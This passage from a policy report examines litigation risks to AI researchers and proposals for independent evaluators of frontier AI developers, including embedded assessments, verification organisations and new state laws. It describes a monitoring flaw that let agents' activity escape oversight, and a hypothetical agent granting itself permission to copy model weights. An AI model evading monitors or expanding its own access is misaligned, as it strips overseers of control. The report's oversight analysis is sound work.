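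OpenAI had a legitimate interest in knowing whether Musk, its opponent in court, was secretly paying its critics, and Encode had chosen to take a position in the case, so questions about money from Musk were justified. It's much harder to see why OpenAI needed Johnston's conversations with journalists and lawmakers, since financial records would have answered most questions about his funding. Demanding such conversations can discourage people from talking to a small watchdog, even if the company doesn't intend to silence it.

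*OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that on 29 August 2025 a judge blocked further OpenAI requests for evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company and about Meta's possible involvement, saying these subjects must wait. By October, Johnston had avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted, while the court reconsidered how much evidence the company could collect, according to Field. But insurers had refused to cover his organisation, a serious problem for a group that criticises rich companies.

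No public ruling appears to have settled whether the subpoenas to the non-profits were proper. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that OpenAI had won the trial against Musk by May 2026. That win does not show that any of the critics were working for Musk.

### How a lawsuit can reach a researcher's notes

In an American lawsuit, either side can subpoena documents or testimony from people who are not part of the dispute. The recipient can object, negotiate a narrower request or ask the judge to cancel the subpoena. The judge considers how relevant the evidence is and how much trouble producing it would cause. A protective order can restrict who may read the evidence. Anyone who ignores a subpoena risks being held in contempt of court.

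A promise of confidentiality does not normally defeat a subpoena. OpenAI's researcher terms make an exception for disclosures that the law compels, and an informal promise to a friend has even less legal force. Many American courts give journalists some protection for their sources, and a researcher who publishes reports could ask for similar treatment. Academics have occasionally won such protection. In 1998 a federal appeals court let two business professors withhold interviews with Netscape employees that Microsoft wanted for its defence in an antitrust case. A researcher who works alone can't count on the same result, and may struggle to pay a lawyer to argue for it.

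Suppose a researcher reports, based on conversations with three employees, that a developer ignored failed safety tests. An investor then sues the developer and subpoenas the researcher's notes. The notes don't name the employees, but they include job titles, meeting dates and a phrase from an internal document. A protective order might keep the notes from becoming public but still let the developer's lawyers read them, which would do little to protect the employees. The researcher would need to ask the judge for permission to remove the identifying details, or for tighter limits on who sees them.

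Cases involving OpenAI show how courts can force the disclosure of private records. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever to hand over a memo that people outside the company had known only as "self-deleting". When Sutskever testified, Musk's side learned that the memo was still available. A second judge upheld the order two weeks later, writing that OpenAI's board had reviewed the memo before it fired Sam Altman in 2023 (MLex, 2025). Disappearing messages also don't reliably protect a source, since the other person may have kept a copy.

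Litigants can also demand evidence that surfaced in another case. The private journal of Greg Brockman, another co-founder, came to light in Musk's lawsuit. In March 2026 a judge in separate copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to produce it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). In May, Bloomberg Law reported that the same judge had made OpenAI hand over testimony from the Musk case. Sutskever and Brockman were central figures in these disputes, and a judge would probably be more reluctant to order disclosure of an unconnected researcher's papers.

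The copyright case also involved a sample of 20 million chatbot logs, with rules for removing details that could identify users. A researcher who asks a chatbot to summarise an interview creates another record that someone might later demand. Removing names from the log might not conceal the identity of a source whose story only a few people know.

The best protection is to record fewer identifying details. Researchers can also delete old notes on a regular schedule, but they must stop once they expect a lawsuit, because destroying relevant evidence can bring penalties. Before a source shares anything, the researcher should explain that a court could force them to disclose the information. Confidentiality is also limited in official whistleblower channels. The EU Directive requires authorities to conceal a whistleblower's identity unless the law requires them to reveal it for an investigation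 or court case, and they must normally warn the person first.

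## Proposals for common rules and independent verification

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated their 2026 agreements with evaluators one at a time, so the secrecy rules differ. Readers can't easily compare the resulting reports, and each new evaluator has to bargain for rights that another group may already have won. Several organisations have proposed common terms. Some legislators want to go further and have governments decide who counts as an independent evaluator.

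### GovAI's terms for evaluators inside companies

The most detailed proposal comes from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four amounts of information that the public might receive about an assessment.

| Level | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that an assessment took place | The developer faces no public pressure to fix anything |
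| A statement | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | People may mistake taking part for passing |
| A summary report | Scope, main findings, the evaluators' access, limitations and recommendations | Readers can't check the evidence |
| A detailed report | All of this, plus methods, evidence and unresolved questions | It takes more work and could expose more secrets |

They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Before each one appears, the developer could correct factual errors and redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, but it could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions. The developer would then publish a response listing the recommendations it accepts, a timetable for carrying them out, and its reasons for rejecting the rest. This response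 would be valuable because readers can learn from a redaction statement what they are missing, but not whether anyone fixed the problem.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. They think this might persuade reluctant companies to take part. But it would also replace a detailed report with only that basic information when the findings were worst, and they leave it out of their final recommendations. An evaluator who has to accept such a clause should at least insist on the right to say that the developer used it.

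The proposed contract would give evaluators the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The developer would grant requests for relevant information by default and explain any refusal. It would promise not to sue over testing within the agreed scope or over findings reported through the agreed process. The contract would also preserve whistleblowing rights and protect individual evaluators from retaliation by the developer or their own organisation. An organisation that fears losing its access has a reason to silence an employee who wants to report something.

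#### Taking a concern higher

Charnock and colleagues propose an escalation procedure for dangers too urgent to wait for a quarterly report. Evaluators would first take a concern to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be formally accountable for the company's response. They would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, they would send a largely unredacted report to a government body.

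The recommended starting terms include only the steps inside the company. The proposal treats the government step as a high-priority extension because companies might refuse to host evaluators who could report them. It doesn't specify how serious a concern must be before an evaluator can escalate it. This is a significant gap, because two parties who disagree about a danger will probably also disagree about whether it is serious enough to escalate. One solution would be to let the evaluator alone decide when to approach the board, since an unnecessary board discussion does little harm, and to set a stricter test for going to the government.

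METR's public account of its three weeks at Anthropic describes no formal escalation procedure. METR found a bug that had left some of the activity of Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. A formal procedure would have added little in that case, because Anthropic agreed that it had a problem.

### Where the other proposals agree and conflict

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for a credible independent evaluation. According to Adan and colleagues, evaluators need at least open-ended use of the model and ideally a view of its internal workings. They need enough computing power and time to explore, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. In 2026 the Forum endorsed embedded assessments and set conditions for them. As Charnock and colleagues describe these conditions,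 evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the outcome.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, examines what an outsider's access might let someone steal or damage. It draws on workshops and interviews with 39 experts, some from AI companies, and received financial support from Google. The paper divides access into three levels, from sending ordinary requests to full access to a model's internals, and rates each kind of access against risks such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. Every kind carries some risk, but permission to alter a model's internals carries the most because an intruder could use it to plant hidden behaviour.

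The proposed contract terms mostly protect the developer. Evaluators would have to report a dangerous capability to the developer within a set number of hours of discovering it, destroy data, and accept an expiry date for their access. In return, researchers acting in good faith would get a safe harbour.

The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessment from the developers' perspective, as a complement to a company's internal processes, never a replacement for them. It expects assessors to prove they can protect privileged information before receiving any. In its 2025 report, it listed subjects that still needed work, including protocols for sharing findings.

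All of these groups accept that evaluators should sign confidentiality agreements and keep model weights, training methods and usable attack instructions out of public reports. They disagree about how much evaluators should see. The Frontier Model Forum wants to give them no more information than necessary, while the AI Evaluator Forum sets out the least they need to do their work. Hurel and colleagues observe that nobody has settled what "adequate access" means.

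METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it is to decide in advance what an evaluator needs. METR found that changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify the activity of Anthropic's own agents, so most of it would probably have escaped monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. No one could have listed beforehand the documents needed to find it, which is a good argument for granting evaluators' requests by default.

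The proposals also conflict over how long evaluators should have access and whether they should destroy their data afterward. Hurel and colleagues treat prolonged access as a security risk, whereas Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay permanently because a company's systems change so quickly. Short-lived passwords that the developer renews each month would satisfy both. The conflict over destroying data is harder to resolve, because an evaluator who has deleted the logs can't support a warning that the developer denies. Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts could place evaluators' notes in escrow with a third party, which would keep the evidence available without letting evaluators keep it themselves.

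GovAI's terms require a public report, and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions let evaluators control the content of their reports. The RUSI controls and the Frontier Model Forum's account don't require a public report, partly because RUSI set out to make access secure. A contract that used only RUSI's security terms would leave evaluators with many duties and no right to speak publicly.

### Independent verification organisations

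Under all of these terms, a developer can still decline to invite anyone. Proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs) would move some of that power to public institutions. An IVO is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets specified requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system of IVOs could work.

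A separate oversight body would license the IVOs and inspect their work. Before an evaluation, the IVO would record the question it meant to answer, the version of the system and the evidence it needed. If the company objected to sharing some of that evidence, it could propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. If information was still missing, the IVO would report what it could not assess. It could also find the evidence insufficient, so a company could not pass by withholding documents.

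Some readers would see more of the results than others. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, including confidential material. A regulator or court would also receive it if the company needed to correct something. A business using the model would learn how it performed in that business's own setting, but would not see the developer's trade secrets. The public would get a structured statement of what the IVO had tested, the overall result and its limitations.

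The public would therefore learn less than it would from GovAI's detailed reports, but officials would learn much more. Kalkar and colleagues are wary of embedded assessment in general, arguing that it gets people used to evaluation on the developers' terms and directs attention to catastrophes and away from more common harms. A hospital or an employer needs to know what a system does in its own workplace, and six people in a developer's office are unlikely to find that out.

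#### What California and Illinois have enacted

In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which lets organisations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to Kalkar and colleagues, applicants must demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods", and organisations must have the designation by 2028 to act as IVOs. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

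Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit ..." with the law's section on safety frameworks, in a passage quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The audits begin in 2028. Kalkar and colleagues add that auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" from frontier companies. The developer will presumably pay the auditor, so financial independence probably means something narrower, such as owning no shares in the company and not relying on it for most of the auditor's income.

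A compliance audit also differs from a risk assessment. The same section requires each developer to publish a framework describing, among other things, how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had met every requirement even if its plan for handling those risks was poor.

Kalkar and colleagues compare these three laws and list no duty to publish audit results under any of them. The Illinois audit clause also doesn't specify who may read the audit, so a public right to see it would have to come from another part of the law. Auditors should check whether that right exists before promising anyone a public report.

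Other legislatures are trying different designs. Connecticut's pilot will approve up to five IVOs, and companies that pass can use the result to support their case in civil lawsuits. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require licensed IVOs to assess the largest developers every six months. A separate federal draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, a much broader protection than the contractual one GovAI proposes.

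### A danger that the board ignores

Suppose an evaluator at a large developer discovers that an AI agent used for internal research can approve its own requests for wider permissions. The logs show that the agent has twice given itself the ability to copy model weights, although it has not copied any. The executive responsible for safety won't restrict the agent because that would delay a training run. The developer calls the logs and the permission rules trade secrets, and the board hears the evidence but does nothing.

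| Terms | What the developer learns | What the government learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's starting terms | Everything, including at board level | Nothing through the agreement | The finding, in the next report, probably without the logs |
| GovAI's terms with the government step | Everything, including at board level | A largely unredacted account | The same |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | The findings | No set route | Whatever the evaluator can say without breaking confidentiality |
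| RUSI's controls | The danger, within a set number of hours | No set route | No required report |
| Frontier Model Forum's account | The findings | No set route | No required report |
| IVOs as Kalkar and colleagues propose | Everything | Everything, if the oversight body is public or a regulator must step in | The overall result and its limitations |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Possibly nothing, since no assessment is compulsory | Possibly nothing | Possibly nothing |
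| Illinois's SB 315 | Any breach of the law's requirements that the annual audit finds | Depends on who may read the audit | Depends on who may read the audit |

Under GovAI's terms, the trade secret claim should cover the logs and the rules but not the conclusion, which has little commercial value. The developer has a better argument on security grounds, because until the flaw is fixed, an attacker could learn from even a general description which agent to hijack. That argument still applies because the developer has refused to fix the flaw.

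A deadline for repairs would solve much of this problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could recommend a period for repairs and then check the result. A contract could add that, after that period, the developer may redact the technical details of the flaw but not its existence. They do not name anyone to settle a dispute over a redaction. If the developer deleted the finding anyway, the evaluator could say that the redaction was material, and readers would know that something important was missing but not what.

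California officials might still learn about the agent, because SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the developer writes that summary and might argue that an agent that has copied nothing poses no such risk. An evaluator who wanted to contact officials directly would have to rely on US whistleblower law, which protects people in that position poorly.

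The board's inaction would matter much less under the IVO proposal, because the oversight body would already have the full report. The company couldn't reasonably claim that the logs were too secret to share with a body bound to protect them. But someone with legal powers would still have to act. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has proposed a draft federal bill under which the government would step in only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An agent with unauthorised access to model weights might not meet that test until it had used the access.

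The two approaches could be combined. If a regulator automatically received the full version of each quarterly report, the evaluator would not have to decide whether a concern was serious enough to go against the company, and the public would still get a detailed account.

### Leaks to rivals

To keep evaluators from taking secrets to competitors, Charnock and colleagues would require company-owned computers, restrictions on taking copies away, and a waiting period before an evaluator could join a rival. Senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before accepting paid work from certain banks they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators might be less of a risk than the developer's own staff. Their argument is convincing as long as the waiting period covers consulting as well as employment.

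Patent lawsuits offer another precedent. Under a procedure used in a federal court in California, the other side's reviewers examine source code on secured computers, someone logs every inspection, and no copies leave the room. A company that can show its code to a legal opponent under these conditions can probably show a permissions file to an evaluator.

The RUSI ratings suggest that developers worried about theft should pay most attention to who can alter a model or copy its weights. Test results are among the less dangerous things to share overall, though Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidentally exposing them as high. They describe their ratings, which are expert judgements, as indicative. The ratings give little support to keeping a general conclusion secret.

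The IVO proposal creates a new leak risk, because the oversight body would hold confidential reports on every company. A single break-in could reveal weaknesses across the industry. Kalkar and colleagues would require regulators and courts to meet the same security standards as IVOs, but a public agency may struggle to match the security of the companies it oversees.

### Cost

Permanent evaluators are expensive. The United States stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and keeps examiners continuously inside banks with more than $500 billion in assets. There are far fewer frontier developers than banks or nuclear plants, but very few people can do the work. Detailed quarterly reports on only four companies would total sixteen a year, far more than the number of reviews METR has recently written of Anthropic's risk reports.

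Charnock and colleagues expect more of the burden to fall on evaluators than on developers, and acknowledge that evaluators might have to take staff away from testing models before release. Standard contracts would save some of the time now spent on negotiation. Developers may also save money if an evaluator prevents an incident. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

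Companies that volunteer for assessment risk embarrassment and lawsuits over what evaluators find, while a competitor that admits no evaluators avoids both risks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this could discourage participation. This disincentive is one of the stronger arguments for making assessments compulsory.

### Capture by the companies that pay

A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 20% chance of passing a system that ought to fail. If the developer can approach them in turn and publish only the result it likes, the chance that at least one passes the system is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, even if all five are honest. Connecticut's offer of help in court gives companies an extra reason to look for a lenient auditor.

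Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for ratings of their own securities and could go to another agency if the first refused the top grade. They propose a compulsory fund that companies would pay fees into. An independent administrator would choose the IVOs and pay them from the fund. In the example above, a single assigned auditor would bring the chance of a mistaken pass back to 20%. The fund would also hold a reserve for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto these tests.

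The law would have to make the fees compulsory. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust. The body that oversees American company auditors collects fees required by law and can take legal action against companies that don't pay.

Money is only part of the problem, since even unpaid evaluators such as METR depend on developers to invite them. A pooled fund wouldn't change that unless the law also gave IVOs a right of access. Evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same social and professional circles, and Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that the two groups have similar views about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude evaluators from assessing a company if they or their close relatives own shares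 in it, and would bar IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. They admit that nobody yet knows how to measure an ideological conflict of interest.

### Researchers outside the established groups

Rules that make evaluators more trustworthy can also keep newcomers out. RUSI's controls include an assessment of an evaluator's security before it receives access, and an IVO would need certified staff, documented methods and regular inspections. A group with METR's resources could meet these requirements, but a researcher working alone probably could not. Companies are also signing agreements with their chosen evaluators before any public body has decided who is qualified, which lets those evaluators gain experience before others can.

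Kalkar and colleagues would scale the requirements to an organisation's size. A small IVO might need written procedures and declarations of interest but no compliance department. Specialists could join a larger group as subcontractors, and the fund would offer grants to new entrants. These measures would help people who want to become professional evaluators but would do less for an academic who wants to check one claim.

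Subcontracting can also leave the important decisions to others. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which several countries' AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers designed tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and received credit as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis. There is no record of Kenya running the models itself, so it is unclear whether the Kenyan team could have repeated the evaluation if it had doubted the result.

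The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions wouldn't reveal this problem, because they apply to evaluations by organisations that already have access. Adan and colleagues want access to come with control over priorities, methods, publication and continuity. A modest step would be to set aside part of any public fund to pay for computing power that outside researchers could use to repeat published tests. They could then check whether the licensed evaluators' results were correct without seeing a developer's secrets.
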